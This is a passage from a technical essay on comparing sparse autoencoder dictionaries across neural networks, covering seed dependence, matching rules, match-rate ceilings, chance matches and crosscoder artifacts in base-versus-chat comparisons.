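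The choice of network and dictionary size can't account for the whole gap either. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained dictionaries of 32,768 latents on a version of Pythia 160M. At layer 7, 57% of the latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, so the average reappearance rate was at least 54%. Training length doesn't explain the gap, because both teams found that longer training makes dictionaries agree more, yet Paulo and Belrose found less agreement after training on 8 billion tokens than Gerasimov and colleagues did with their usual 1 billion.

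The most likely remaining cause is the matching rule. Paulo and Belrose require both the encoder and decoder vectors to match, whereas Gerasimov and colleagues compare only the decoder vectors. Two latents can add the same direction to the reconstruction but have somewhat different encoder vectors, which determine when they fire. The location in the network may also matter, because Gerasimov and colleagues' main experiment used the residual stream (the running total that each layer adds to and passes on) instead of the MLP's output. A match rate from one paper is therefore a poor baseline for a comparison that uses a different rule or part of the network.

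### Settings that raise or lower the rate

Seed dependence looked like a minor problem before these studies. According to Paulo and Belrose, early work found that over 90% of latents recurred across seeds. That work included *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024), which trained SAEs on GPT-2 with a ReLU and a penalty on the sum of the activations. Paulo and Belrose suggest that their own results differ because the earlier SAEs had smaller dictionaries and a different activation function. Size is a doubtful explanation for the result from Braun and colleagues, whose dictionaries had 46,080 latents, of which about 26,000 were alive in one example.

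The activation function has a clear effect in Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison on layer 7 of GPT-2, where every dictionary had 16,384 latents:

| SAE | Latents active per token | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with a penalty | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
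| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

ReLU dictionaries are the most stable but reconstruct less accurately. Their lower accuracy doesn't fully explain their stability, because the TopK dictionary with 32 active latents has about the same explained variance as the second ReLU dictionary but nearly nine times as many unstable latents. JumpReLU matches the best TopK reconstruction with a third as many unstable latents. Allowing more active latents makes TopK dictionaries less stable, as Paulo and Belrose also found.

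The evidence on dictionary size is mixed. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs seem to agree less as their dictionaries grow. In Gerasimov and colleagues' tests on Gemma 2 2B, the stable share of latents also fell at every layer as dictionaries grew from 16,384 to 65,536 latents. Over the same range, the unstable share rose from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia but fell from 22% to 9% at layer 4 of GPT-2.

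Depth has no consistent effect either. Instability generally fell with depth in GPT-2 and Gemma 2. But in the chemistry network studied in *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers*, dictionaries of different sizes agreed best in the early layers, with an average best cosine above 0.92.

Longer training can remove some orphans, but apparently not all of them. When Gerasimov and colleagues varied the training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share levelled off at about 8%.

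### Two sets of axes for one plane

Two dictionaries can have no latents in common and still represent the same activations equally well. For example, suppose each latent is an arrow drawn from the centre of a flat sheet. The first dictionary has arrows at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, the directions $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$ from the toy network, and the second has arrows at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Any point on the sheet lies on an arrow or between two neighbouring arrows of each dictionary, so each can rebuild it by adding positive amounts of at most two arrows.

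Every arrow in the first dictionary is 60 degrees from its nearest neighbours in the second. The cosine similarity is 0.5, so all six latents are orphans at a threshold of 0.7, even though both dictionaries cover the whole sheet.

Which dictionary is better depends on where the activations lie. If every token has exactly one of the features $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$, the first dictionary needs one active latent per token and the second needs two:

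$$2d_1 = 2(-d_2) + 2(-d_3)$$

Here $-d_2$ and $-d_3$ are the second dictionary's arrows at 300 and 60 degrees. A sparsity limit would favour the first dictionary, so training with any seed should tend towards it. But if the activations are spread evenly around the sheet, turning all the arrows by 60 degrees changes neither the average error nor the average number of active latents. The loss then favours neither dictionary, and the starting weights determine which one training produces.

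In a plane, turning the arrows produces orphans only if the turn is more than about 45 degrees. Orphans appear more easily in higher dimensions, because a direction equally close to four perpendicular axes has a cosine of only 0.5 with each. With 100 axes, the cosine is 0.1.

Peng and colleagues point out another kind of ambiguity, which arises when one feature appears only together with another. Suppose "poodle" is active only when "dog" is, with directions $\mathbf{a}_p$ and $\mathbf{a}_d$ and strengths $z_p$ and $z_d$. Then for any positive $\lambda$,

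$$z_d\mathbf{a}_d + z_p\mathbf{a}_p = (z_d + \lambda z_p)\,\mathbf{a}_d + z_p\,(\mathbf{a}_p - \lambda \mathbf{a}_d).$$

Both sides give the same activation and use the two latents on the same tokens. But if the original directions are orthogonal unit vectors and $\lambda = 1.5$, the new poodle direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.55 with the old one. A cosine rule would reject the pair, even though the two poodle latents' activations are perfectly correlated.

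TopK limits how many latents are active but not how strongly they activate, so its sparsity limit doesn't favor any particular value of $\lambda$. A penalty on the sum of the activations does favor some values over others. This may partly explain why ReLU dictionaries are more stable, though neither team tested it.

### Do real dictionaries share the subspace?

Gerasimov and colleagues looked for this kind of ambiguity in their GPT-2 dictionaries. A subspace is the generalisation of the flat sheet to any number of dimensions. They first measured how many dimensions the unstable latents occupy, using the effective rank of their decoder vectors:

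$$\text{ER} = \exp\left(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\right), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

The singular values $\sigma_k$ measure how far the vectors extend in each of a set of perpendicular directions. If the vectors extend equally far in two directions and not at all in the others, the effective rank is 2. If they extend nine times as far in one of those two directions as in the other, the effective rank is about 1.4.

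For equal numbers of latents, unstable latents had an effective rank of 59% to 65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for stable ones. The unstable latents are therefore more concentrated, but they still occupy some 450 to 500 dimensions, far more than the two dimensions of a plane.

The researchers then took the main directions of the unstable latents in one dictionary and measured how much of the variance in another dictionary's unstable latents these directions captured. They captured nearly as much as the second dictionary's own main directions did. This comparison is essential because even a random 450-dimensional subspace would capture about 59% of the squared length of random vectors in 768 dimensions.

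The researchers also tested whether the unstable latents lie in a distinctive region. They trained a linear classifier to identify one dictionary's unstable latents from their decoder vectors, then applied it to another dictionary. It did almost as well there, with F1 scores of roughly 0.7. If a tenth of latents are unstable, labelling every latent unstable would score about 0.18. The unstable region therefore recurs across seeds, even though the individual latents in it differ.

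To check that a shared subspace can cause instability, Gerasimov and colleagues planted 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in unrelated directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Eight features were active at a time. TopK SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the first 80 almost perfectly, but the latents for the 20 features in the plane had a reappearance rate of only about 0.25.

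Rotating latents within a plane can't fully explain that low match rate. If each dictionary had 20 latents spread around the plane, almost every latent would have a neighbour within 45 degrees in the other dictionary and so count as matched. Many of the latents probably point partly out of the plane, perhaps because they blend in other features. The experiment still shows that crowding features into a small subspace makes them hard to recover individually. Gerasimov and colleagues say that this mechanism may not account for every unstable latent in a real network.

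### When the training data change

Researchers who compare two networks often use dictionaries trained on different text, and that difference can create additional orphans. A concept that is common in one body of text and rare in the other may get a latent in only one dictionary, even if both dictionaries describe the same network.

Peng and colleagues' theory predicts that two such dictionaries share the features that are common in both collections. The match rates of 26% to 59% on their text-embedding models fit this prediction. When the researchers replaced the SAEs with principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, at most 15% of directions matched and the median was 1%. Similar overall statistics in the two collections therefore don't fully explain the overlap between SAEs.

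It also doesn't come mainly from latents with several possible partners. When Peng and colleagues counted only pairs in which neither latent had another candidate above the threshold, the range was still 25% to 57%. Matching by activations instead of directions gave 22% to 61%. Activation matching would resolve the kind of ambiguity in the poodle example, so that ambiguity doesn't seem to be the main source of orphans in these dictionaries.

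The 26% to 59% range overlaps with the 30% to 42% that Paulo and Belrose found when they changed only the seed. The networks and matching rules differ, so this overlap doesn't show that the choice of text has no effect on the match rate. To isolate that effect, a researcher needs a match rate for the same network, matching rule and dictionary size, with a new seed and the original text.

The amount of data matters as well. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and matched each against a reference SAE trained on 500 million. They used Paulo and Belrose's strict rule. The percentages below are the latents with a match in the reference:

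| Network and SAE | 5 million tokens | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, ReLU | 28% | 41% | 47% |
| Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK | 2% | 17% | 29% |
| Qwen3 8B, ReLU | 19% | 25% | 30% |
| Qwen3 8B, BatchTopK | 1% | 9% | 18% |
| Pythia 160M, ReLU | 24% | 29% | 32% |
| Pythia 160M, BatchTopK | 2% | 8% | 15% |

Reconstruction hardly reflects these differences. Ghosh and colleagues measured how much of the network's predictive ability remains when the reconstruction replaces the activation. For BatchTopK on Gemma, the average gap between the smallest budget and the reference was only 0.007 on a scale where 1 means full recovery. A dictionary can therefore score almost as well as the reference on this measure when only 2% of its latents have a close match there.

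Many unmatched latents come close to matching. In the same 5-million-token dictionaries for Gemma, matching by encoder and by decoder vectors gave the same partner for 67% of latents, although few pairs reached a cosine of 0.7. The share of latents with a match also depends heavily on the threshold. For BatchTopK on Pythia with 50 million tokens, it was 62% at a threshold of 0.3, 38% at 0.5 and 15% at 0.7. But getting the same partner from encoder and decoder vectors is weak evidence of a shared feature. In one pair with a cosine between 0.4 and 0.6, one latent responded to medical words and the other to mathematical expressions and code.

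These rates may not measure the effect of data alone. Ghosh and colleagues say that they kept the number of training steps fixed, but also that they used each activation once, in batches of 2,048. These statements are hard to reconcile, because using each activation once would allow about 2,400 updates for the smallest budget and about 244,000 for the reference. In that case, the low match rates could come from unfinished training.

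The SAEs may also have started from the same weights. In two of the three example pairs, both latents have the same position number in their dictionaries, which would be very unlikely with different seeds. If the seeds were the same, the rates are probably higher than they would be with different ones. The results are good evidence that lightly trained dictionaries produce many orphans, but the exact percentages aren't a reliable guide to how much data a comparison needs.

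### Is there a unique list of features?

Paulo and Belrose conclude from seed dependence that an SAE's features are one useful way to divide up activation space, not a complete list of what the network uses. If they are right, it makes little sense to ask whether a second dictionary "missed" an orphan's feature, because the feature was partly a product of the first dictionary.

About half of the latents on GPT-2 recurred in nearly every one of 95 other dictionaries, which would be surprising if many different divisions were equally good. The training method doesn't automatically produce this recurrence either. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, although many of the latents still had convincing explanations. Stability is evidence for a feature but not proof, because recurring latents could still share a systematic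 error, such as a blend of two features that SAEs learn with every seed.

Neither the unstable latents nor the recurring subspace shows whether the network has a unique list of features. The activations might spread continuously through the shared subspace, as in a feature manifold, and then no set of axes would be the right one. Or the subspace might contain a definite set of features that the SAEs can't separate. The experiment with 20 planted features in a plane shows that this second case is possible, because the latents were unstable even though a correct list existed.

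A theorem by Peng and colleagues helps explain when a list of features could be unique. Suppose $M$ features describe the activations exactly, with at most $K$ active at once, and the features occur in sufficiently varied combinations. Then any other dictionary of the same size and sparsity must contain the same features, and any smaller dictionary must sometimes use at least twice as many active latents.

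The theorem also requires that no combination of up to $2K$ feature directions comes close to cancelling out. Features crowded into a plane violate this condition whenever $K$ is at least 2, because any three directions in a plane have a combination that cancels exactly. This agrees with the planted experiment, where only the spread-out features recurred. But the theorem assumes exact reconstruction, so it doesn't guarantee that the stable latents of a real SAE are the network's own features.

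One practical response is to build a dictionary from latents that recur. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 with the highest reappearance rates and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable latents. Using such dictionaries for both networks should remove many of the orphans caused by the seed. However, this selection leaves out many latents in the unstable region, so both dictionaries could miss any features there without producing an orphan.

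## How much of the mismatch between two networks comes from their dictionaries?

Orphans between two networks can come from a real difference between the networks or from the dictionaries and the matching rule. To estimate the share of each, researchers can compare the two networks and then, as a control, run the same comparison between two dictionaries of one network. Two studies from 2024 did this on language models.

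### Pythia and Mamba

Wang and colleagues compared Pythia-160M, which has 12 layers, with a 130-million-parameter Mamba model, which has 24. Both were trained on the same dataset and use the same tokenizer. The researchers trained an SAE with 24,576 latents on the residual stream after every layer of each network. For each Pythia latent, they took its highest correlation with any of the roughly 590,000 Mamba latents from all layers, measured across a million tokens of web text.

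They then repeated the search on a Pythia trained from another seed, and on a second set of SAEs for the original Pythia:

| Where the search looked for a match | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| New SAEs on the same Pythia | 0.81 |
| SAEs on a Pythia with another seed | 0.76 |
| SAEs on Mamba | 0.74 |

Perfect agreement would give a score of 1, so retraining only the SAEs lowers it by 0.19. Retraining the network lowers it by another 0.05, and changing the architecture by another 0.02. By this estimate, about 73% of the shortfall comes from the dictionaries and 8% from the architecture. More than 30% of Pythia's latents had a match in Mamba above 0.95, whereas individual neurons in the two networks showed almost no similarity.

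The 0.02 for architecture is probably too low. Mamba has twice as many layers as Pythia, so the search in Mamba had twice as many candidates as the other two searches, and the best match from a larger set tends to score higher. A fairer search would have used every other Mamba layer, since most matches were at about the same relative depth. Searching every layer also hides some failures of the dictionaries. The residual stream carries many features through several layers, so a feature that one layer's dictionary missed may have a latent in the next layer's dictionary.

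Wang and colleagues also compared individual latents, subtracting each one's best correlation in the reseeded Pythia from its best correlation in Mamba. The difference was near zero for over 60% of latents and between −0.22 and 0.14 for 90%. Architecture can hardly explain why a latent would match better in Mamba than in another Pythia, so the positive differences roughly indicate how much randomness in training affects the scores. The negative differences are only somewhat larger.

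When the researchers replaced Mamba with RWKV, another recurrent design, the correlations were slightly lower. They suggest SAE training may be the reason and don't conclude that RWKV is less similar to Pythia. Training two sets of SAEs on RWKV and comparing them would help settle this, because a low correlation between them would point to the dictionaries as the cause.

### Matches between transformers

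Lan and colleagues wanted to know whether matched latents are arranged in the same way in both networks. They paired each latent with its most correlated counterpart, then dropped pairs that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces or padding, pairs that shared none of their top-activating tokens, pairs with a correlation below 0.1, and cases where several latents had the same partner. Typically about 20% of pairs remained.

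A latent for commas can have a perfect counterpart and still fail the filter, so that 20% isn't a match rate. The researchers compared the geometry of the decoder vectors in the remaining pairs. Their main score, SVCCA, measures how well linear maps can align two sets of paired vectors, with a maximum of 1. It was 0.70 between a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and one of Gemma 2 9B, compared with 0.009 when they paired the same latents at random. This is good evidence that the matched latents are arranged similarly, but it doesn't show what happened to the other 80%.

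In the controls, the share of pairs that survived the filters depended heavily on the dictionaries. With public SAEs trained on about 8 billion tokens, 20% to 30% of pairs survived. With SAEs that Lan and colleagues trained themselves on 100 million tokens, only 2% to 4% did, although these SAEs still explained 75% of the variance on average. The low range includes comparisons within a single network, such as 3.5% to 3.9% for two dictionaries of different sizes for Pythia-70m. With dictionaries like these, a result of 3% between two networks would not show whether the networks differ.

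Fine-tuned models provide another control, because a fine-tuned network usually differs from the original far less than a newly trained one does. About 50% of pairs survived between Gemma 1 2B and its instruction-tuned version at the same layer. For Gemma 2 9B and its tuned version, the average was 22%, though this includes comparisons between different layers. Lan and colleagues accept that the unmatched parts of the dictionaries may reflect the limits of SAEs, and don't conclude that the networks lack those features.

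### Reading a match rate against its ceiling

The match rate between two dictionaries of one network serves as a ceiling for the rate between networks. Suppose 30% of network A's latents have a match in network B's dictionary, and 42% have a match in a second dictionary of A. The cross-network rate is then

$$\frac{0.30}{0.42} \approx 71\%$$

of the ceiling.

Let $q$ be the chance that B represents a feature for which A has a latent, and let $s$ be the chance that a new dictionary produces a match for a feature its network represents. If $s$ is the same for both networks and for every feature, the cross-network rate is $qs$ and the ceiling is $s$, so their ratio, 71%, is $q$. Out of every 100 latents of A, 30 have a match, about 41 are orphans although B represents the feature, and about 29 are orphans because B lacks it. About 59% of the 70 orphans would then be failures of the dictionaries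 or the matching rule rather than differences between the networks.

The 71% covers only features that A's first dictionary learned, so it says nothing about how many of A's other features B shares.

Each network also has its own possible ceiling. When a search starts from A's latents, B's dictionary may have missed something, which is a reason to measure the ceiling on B. But some of A's latents may come from training noise and represent no feature, and only a second dictionary of A would expose those. If B's ceiling were 60% instead of 42%, the same 30% would be half of the ceiling. Running both controls gives a range, here 50% to 71%, which shows the uncertainty better than either figure alone.

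### When the ratio misleads

The two rates must come from the same matching rule. For example, Paulo and Belrose's 42% for Pythia-160M couldn't serve as the ceiling for most comparisons between networks, because they matched features by direction, while those comparisons usually use correlated activations.

Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that similarity of direction and similarity of activation can disagree completely, even when both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly. For instance, two latents could add the same direction but fire on separate halves of the text, which gives a cosine of 1 and an activation similarity of 0. Conversely, if two features at right angles always occur together at equal strength, their latents have a cosine of 0 and an activation similarity of 1. Real dictionaries are seldom so extreme,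 and Peng and colleagues got similar ranges from both rules on text-embedding models. But nobody can predict how much two rules will disagree on a new pair of networks.

The dictionaries used to set the ceiling must also be as well trained as those in the main comparison. Lan and colleagues trained two sets of SAEs with different seeds on Pythia-70m, using 100 million tokens, and got an average SVCCA score of 0.376 between corresponding layers. The two Gemma models scored 0.70, which is 186% of that figure, so it can't serve as their ceiling. On a one-layer model trained on children's stories, two ReLU dictionaries with different seeds scored 0.94.

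Differences in dictionary size can also cause mismatches. Lan and colleagues compared a dictionary of 65,536 latents for Llama 3 8B Instruct with one of 32,768 for Llama 3.1 8B. Under one-to-one pairing, at most half of the larger dictionary's latents can have a partner, however similar the networks are. Measuring the ceiling for a search that starts from the larger dictionary would require a second Llama 3 dictionary with 32,768 latents.

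Even with equal sizes and the same rule, one average can hide the differences that matter most. Suppose half of A's latents stand for common features and half for rare ones. A second dictionary of A matches 80% of the common latents and 20% of the rare ones, so the ceiling is 50%. If B represents every common feature and none of the rare ones, the cross-network rate is 40%:

| Latents of A | Match in a second dictionary of A | Match in B | Ratio |
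|---|---|---|---|
| Common half | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| Rare half | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| All | 50% | 40% | 80% |

The overall ratio of 80% suggests that B has most of what A has, but B has none of the rare features. The remedy is to divide the latents into bands by firing rate and calculate a ratio for each band. In the bands for rare features, the ceiling will often be so low that the ratio is very uncertain, and the researcher should then report that the comparison is inconclusive for those features.

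Wang and colleagues' results include a real case of such a mix. Correlations were higher when they searched from Mamba's latents to Pythia's than from Pythia's to Mamba's, although the networks and dictionaries were the same. They attribute this mainly to Mamba's larger share of layers with simple features, which match more easily.

GPT-4o also rated how complex each latent was. More complex latents had lower correlations in Mamba and the reseeded Pythia, but the trend was weaker for new SAEs on the same network. So for complex features, more of the mismatch may come from the networks than the averages of 0.81 and 0.74 suggest. Part of that mismatch could still come from two networks responding most strongly to different examples of the same theme.

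### The text sample has a frequency floor too

A latent can't be matched if it never fires in the text used for matching, however well it represents its feature. For example, a latent that fires once per 10 million tokens is expected to fire 0.1 times in a million tokens.

A latent also has to fire many times before its correlation with another latent can be estimated accurately. Suppose two latents fire equally often and coincide on half of their firings, which gives a true correlation of about 0.5. The measured value will usually be between 0.2 and 0.8 with ten firings, and between 0.4 and 0.6 with a hundred. A researcher needs a billion tokens to expect a hundred firings from a latent that fires once per 10 million tokens.

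Whether the dictionary or the text is the tighter limit depends on their sizes. If the frequency rule from Claude 3 Sonnet carries over and all latents are alive, a concept at a dictionary's threshold should appear this many times in the samples from 2024:

| Comparison | Tokens for matching | Latents (smaller dictionary) | Expected occurrences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M and Mamba (Wang and colleagues) | 1,000,000 | 24,576 | 41 |
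| Gemma 1 2B and Gemma 2 2B (Lan and colleagues) | 22,500 | 16,384 | 1.4 |
| Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m (Lan and colleagues) | 30,000 | 32,768 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 (Lan and colleagues) | 10,000 | 32,768 | 0.3 |

Wang and colleagues had enough text to test most of what their dictionaries were likely to learn. In Lan and colleagues' comparisons, the amount of text was the tighter limit, and many latents for rare features had no real chance of a reliable match. Lan and colleagues found similar SVCCA scores with 90,000 tokens, but those scores depend on the pairs that pass the filters, so they could stay the same while most rare latents remained untestable.

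The number of documents matters as well as the number of tokens. Lan and colleagues took their 30,000 tokens from 100 passages. If a topic appears in one passage in a thousand, a sample of 100 passages has a 90% chance of missing it, however often the relevant passages mention it.

Suvorikova and colleagues account for these limits in their statistics. They treat whole documents as the units of the sample, since tokens from one document aren't independent, and estimate how much the results would change with different documents. If a latent in the comparison never fires in a sample, they flag that sample as invalid. A comparison of two networks needs a similar rule, because counting latents that never fire as orphans lowers the match rate. If 20% of A's latents never fire and 30% of all its latents have a match, the match rate among the latents that fire is 37.5%. The same rule should apply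 when measuring the ceiling.

### Chance matches

The opposite error is matching two unrelated latents. A larger dictionary contains more candidates, so the best match score rises even if none of them is a true counterpart.

Latents that fire only once in the sample are the most exposed. If a latent in A and a latent in B each fire on one token, and it happens to be the same token, their correlation is 1. Suppose 10,000 of B's latents fire exactly once, at random places in a sample of 30,000 tokens. The chance that at least one coincides with A's single firing is

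$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{30{,}000}\right)^{10{,}000} \approx 28\%.$$

With 20,000 such latents, the chance of a false perfect match is 49%. With 10,000 in a sample of a million tokens, it is only 1%. A small sample therefore makes some rare latents look like orphans and matches others perfectly by accident. Checking on the same text that the two latents share a top token doesn't help, because a perfect match already means they fired on the same token. Requiring a minimum number of firings removes most of these accidental matches.

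In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, untrained vision SAEs with larger dictionaries scored higher on real data. This held for both vision models tested and for both image collections, one of birds and one of everyday scenes, whether the researchers matched a human label to one latent or to a small group of latents.

The researchers corrected for this by subtracting the untrained score, and a similar correction works for match rates. If a latent with no true counterpart still has a chance $c$ of clearing the threshold, both the cross-network rate $m$ and the ceiling $s$ include accidental matches, and the corrected ratio is

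$$\frac{m - c}{s - c}.$$

With the earlier rates of 30% and 42%, a $c$ of 5% lowers the ratio from 71% to 68%, but a $c$ of 20% lowers it to 45%. Ignoring chance matches therefore makes two networks look more alike than they are. The formula assumes that $c$ is the same in both comparisons. If B's dictionary is larger than A's second dictionary, or if the search in B covers more layers, $c$ will be higher for the cross-network comparison.

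Estimating $c$ requires repeating the search where no true match can exist. Lan and colleagues' random pairings don't do this, because they give each latent a random partner instead of searching thousands of candidates for the best one. Their comparison between Pythia-70m and a copy with random weights comes closer. About 1% of pairs survived the filters, compared with 2% to 4% in the other comparisons with similarly trained SAEs. Not all of that 1% is accidental, because the copy kept its trained word embeddings and can contain real features for single tokens. A cleaner baseline would shift one network's activations by a few thousand tokens relative to the other's, which preserves how often each latent fires but breaks the token-by-token correspondence between the networks.

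Subtracting a baseline doesn't remove matches between features that only occur together. The image researchers tested for such matches by changing one attribute in a picture and checking whether the matched latents responded. For TopK SAEs on the bird photographs, the matching score kept rising up to 2,048 latents, but the response to the edits peaked at a small dictionary size and then fell sharply. In the collection of everyday scenes, the latent matched to "sports ball" fired most strongly on four tennis pictures, one of which had no visible ball. Latents from two networks could likewise match even if one responds to the ball and the other to tennis.

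The gap between the best candidate and the runner-up is another useful check. Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, prove a condition for matching latents between layers of one network. The search finds the true best candidate if every measured distance is within $\varepsilon$ of its true value and that candidate is closer than the runner-up by more than $2\varepsilon$. A small text sample makes $\varepsilon$ larger, and a large dictionary with many split latents makes the gap smaller. The condition guarantees only that the search finds the closest latent available, which stands for something else if B's dictionary never learned the feature.

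### Newer matching methods

Recent work by Suvorikova and colleagues uses optimal transport to address feature splitting, one cause of false orphans. They give each latent a weight equal to its share of the dictionary's total squared activation. They then move the weight of one dictionary onto the other in the way that minimises the average dissimilarity between source and destination latents, with each pair counted by the weight moved between them. In their idealised case, a broad latent's whole weight goes to the narrower latents that replace it. In a full dictionary, other latents can also take some of that weight, so the result is less clear-cut.

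They apply the method to dictionaries of the same network. The version based on activations needs only shared text positions, so it could in principle compare two networks. But its total score would barely reflect rare features, because a latent that fires once in 10 million tokens has one ten-thousandth the weight of an equally strong latent that fires once in a thousand.

Another cause of mismatch is that latents with a shared theme can fire most strongly on different examples. Cao and colleagues collect the tokens on which each latent fires most strongly and take the activations at those tokens from one common layer. They then measure the distance between the two latents' sets of activations, so latents can match without firing on the same tokens. They report more accurate matches than with decoder vectors, which they consider unreliable when the two activation spaces are dissimilar. They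 tested the method only within one network, so its performance between networks is unknown.

Different tokenizers used to rule out many comparisons between networks. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *SharedSAE* for four models of about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. They split each text into the shortest stretches that all four tokenizers can reproduce exactly, and compared the activations at the last token of each stretch. As a baseline, they trained a separate SAE on each model and matched every latent to its most correlated counterpart.

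They found that latents in a single dictionary trained on all four models had correlations between models 1.8 times as high as this baseline. So matching separate dictionaries afterwards seems to miss a good deal of what these models have in common. But the training also rewards agreement directly, because each model's latents must help to reconstruct the other models' activations. We therefore can't work out from the factor of 1.8 how many of the baseline's poor matches were due to the separate dictionaries.

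## Do dictionaries trained jointly on two networks avoid the problem?

When both networks share one dictionary, there are no latents to pair, so a matching rule can't leave any unmatched. Researchers at Anthropic introduced such a dictionary, the crosscoder, in 2024. Most studies use it to compare a base model, trained only to predict text, with the same network after fine-tuning, a shorter round of further training that might turn it into a chat assistant. They treat a latent that helps reconstruct the activations of only one network as a sign of a difference between the two.

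### One latent, two decoder vectors

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, describe the standard form. The same text goes through both networks, giving activations $\mathbf{h}^{\text{base}}$ and $\mathbf{h}^{\text{chat}}$. The encoder reads both and gives latent $j$ a single activation, but each network has its own decoder vector for that latent:

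$$f_j = \text{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{e}_j^{\text{base}} \cdot \mathbf{h}^{\text{base}} + \mathbf{e}_j^{\text{chat}} \cdot \mathbf{h}^{\text{chat}} + b_j\right)$$

$$\hat{\mathbf{h}}^{\text{base}} = \mathbf{c}^{\text{base}} + \sum_j f_j\, \mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat{\mathbf{h}}^{\text{chat}} = \mathbf{c}^{\text{chat}} + \sum_j f_j\, \mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}$$

If a latent is no use for rebuilding the base model's activations, its base decoder vector should shrink to nothing. The relative decoder norm measures this:

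$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}\| - \|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\max\left(\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}\|,\, \|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}\|\right)}\right)$$

It is 1 for a latent that only the chat model uses, 0 for one that only the base model uses, and 0.5 for one whose chat and base vectors are equally long. Minder and colleagues call a latent chat-only at 0.9 or above, where its base vector is at most a fifth as long as its chat vector. Shared latents lie between 0.4 and 0.6, and base-only latents at 0.1 or below.

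### False chat-only latents

The original crosscoder is trained to minimize reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty of $\lambda f_j(\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}\|)$ for each latent. Minder and colleagues show that this penalty can produce a chat-only latent for a concept that both networks represent.

In what they call Complete Shrinkage, the penalty forces the base decoder vector to zero even though the base model has the concept. Suppose the concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model, the latent's activation is 1 whenever the concept is present, and $\lambda = 1$. With a base decoder vector of length $b$ in the right direction, the base model's part of the loss on such a token is

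$$(0.4 - b)^2 + b.$$

This is 0.16 at $b = 0$ and rises steadily to 0.4 at $b = 0.4$, where the reconstruction is perfect, so training sets $b$ to zero. The chat vector only shrinks to 0.5, so the relative norm is 1, the same as for a chat-only latent. In general, the base vector vanishes whenever the concept's strength in the base model is below $\lambda/2$. The concept's frequency makes no difference, because the error and the penalty both arise only on tokens with the concept. The part of the concept that the latent doesn't reconstruct stays in the base model's reconstruction error.

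Latent Decoupling is a different failure, in which other latents rebuild the concept in the base model. Suppose both networks represent a concept in the same direction at strength 1 but use it in partly different contexts. Out of 100 tokens, it is present in both networks on 60, in the chat model alone on 20 and in the base model alone on 20. An accurate dictionary would have a shared latent for the 60 tokens and an exclusive latent for each group of 20, with a total penalty of $\lambda(60 \times 2 + 20 + 20) = 160\lambda$. But a chat-only latent and a base-only latent that each fire on 80 tokens rebuild the activations equally well, and their total penalty is also $160\lambda$. The two arrangements have the same loss, but the second uses two latents instead of three, which leaves room in the dictionary for another, and it makes a largely shared concept look like two exclusive ones.

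Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of this kind in a real crosscoder, each consisting of a chat-only and a base-only latent whose decoder vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60% of the pairs, the two latents fired mainly in different contexts. For those pairs, both networks may have the same feature but use it differently.

### Latent scaling

To find false chat-only latents, Minder and colleagues developed a regression they call latent scaling. It takes a latent's chat decoder vector $\mathbf{d}$ and finds the multiple of it, $\beta$, that best fits a set of target vectors $\mathbf{y}_i$, one per token:

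$$\min_\beta \sum_i \|\beta f_i\, \mathbf{d} - \mathbf{y}_i\|^2 = \min_\beta \left(\beta^2 \|\mathbf{d}\|^2 \sum_i f_i^2 \;-\; 2\beta \sum_i f_i\,(\mathbf{d} \cdot \mathbf{y}_i) \;+\; \sum_i \|\mathbf{y}_i\|^2\right)$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $\beta$ to zero gives

$$\beta = \frac{\sum_i f_i\,(\mathbf{d} \cdot \mathbf{y}_i)}{\|\mathbf{d}\|^2 \sum_i f_i^2}.$$

In the simplest case, the latent is either off or active at strength 1, $\mathbf{d}$ has length 1, and each target contains the concept either at strength $\alpha$ or not at all. Then $\beta$ is $\alpha$ times the share of the latent's firings on which the target contains the concept.

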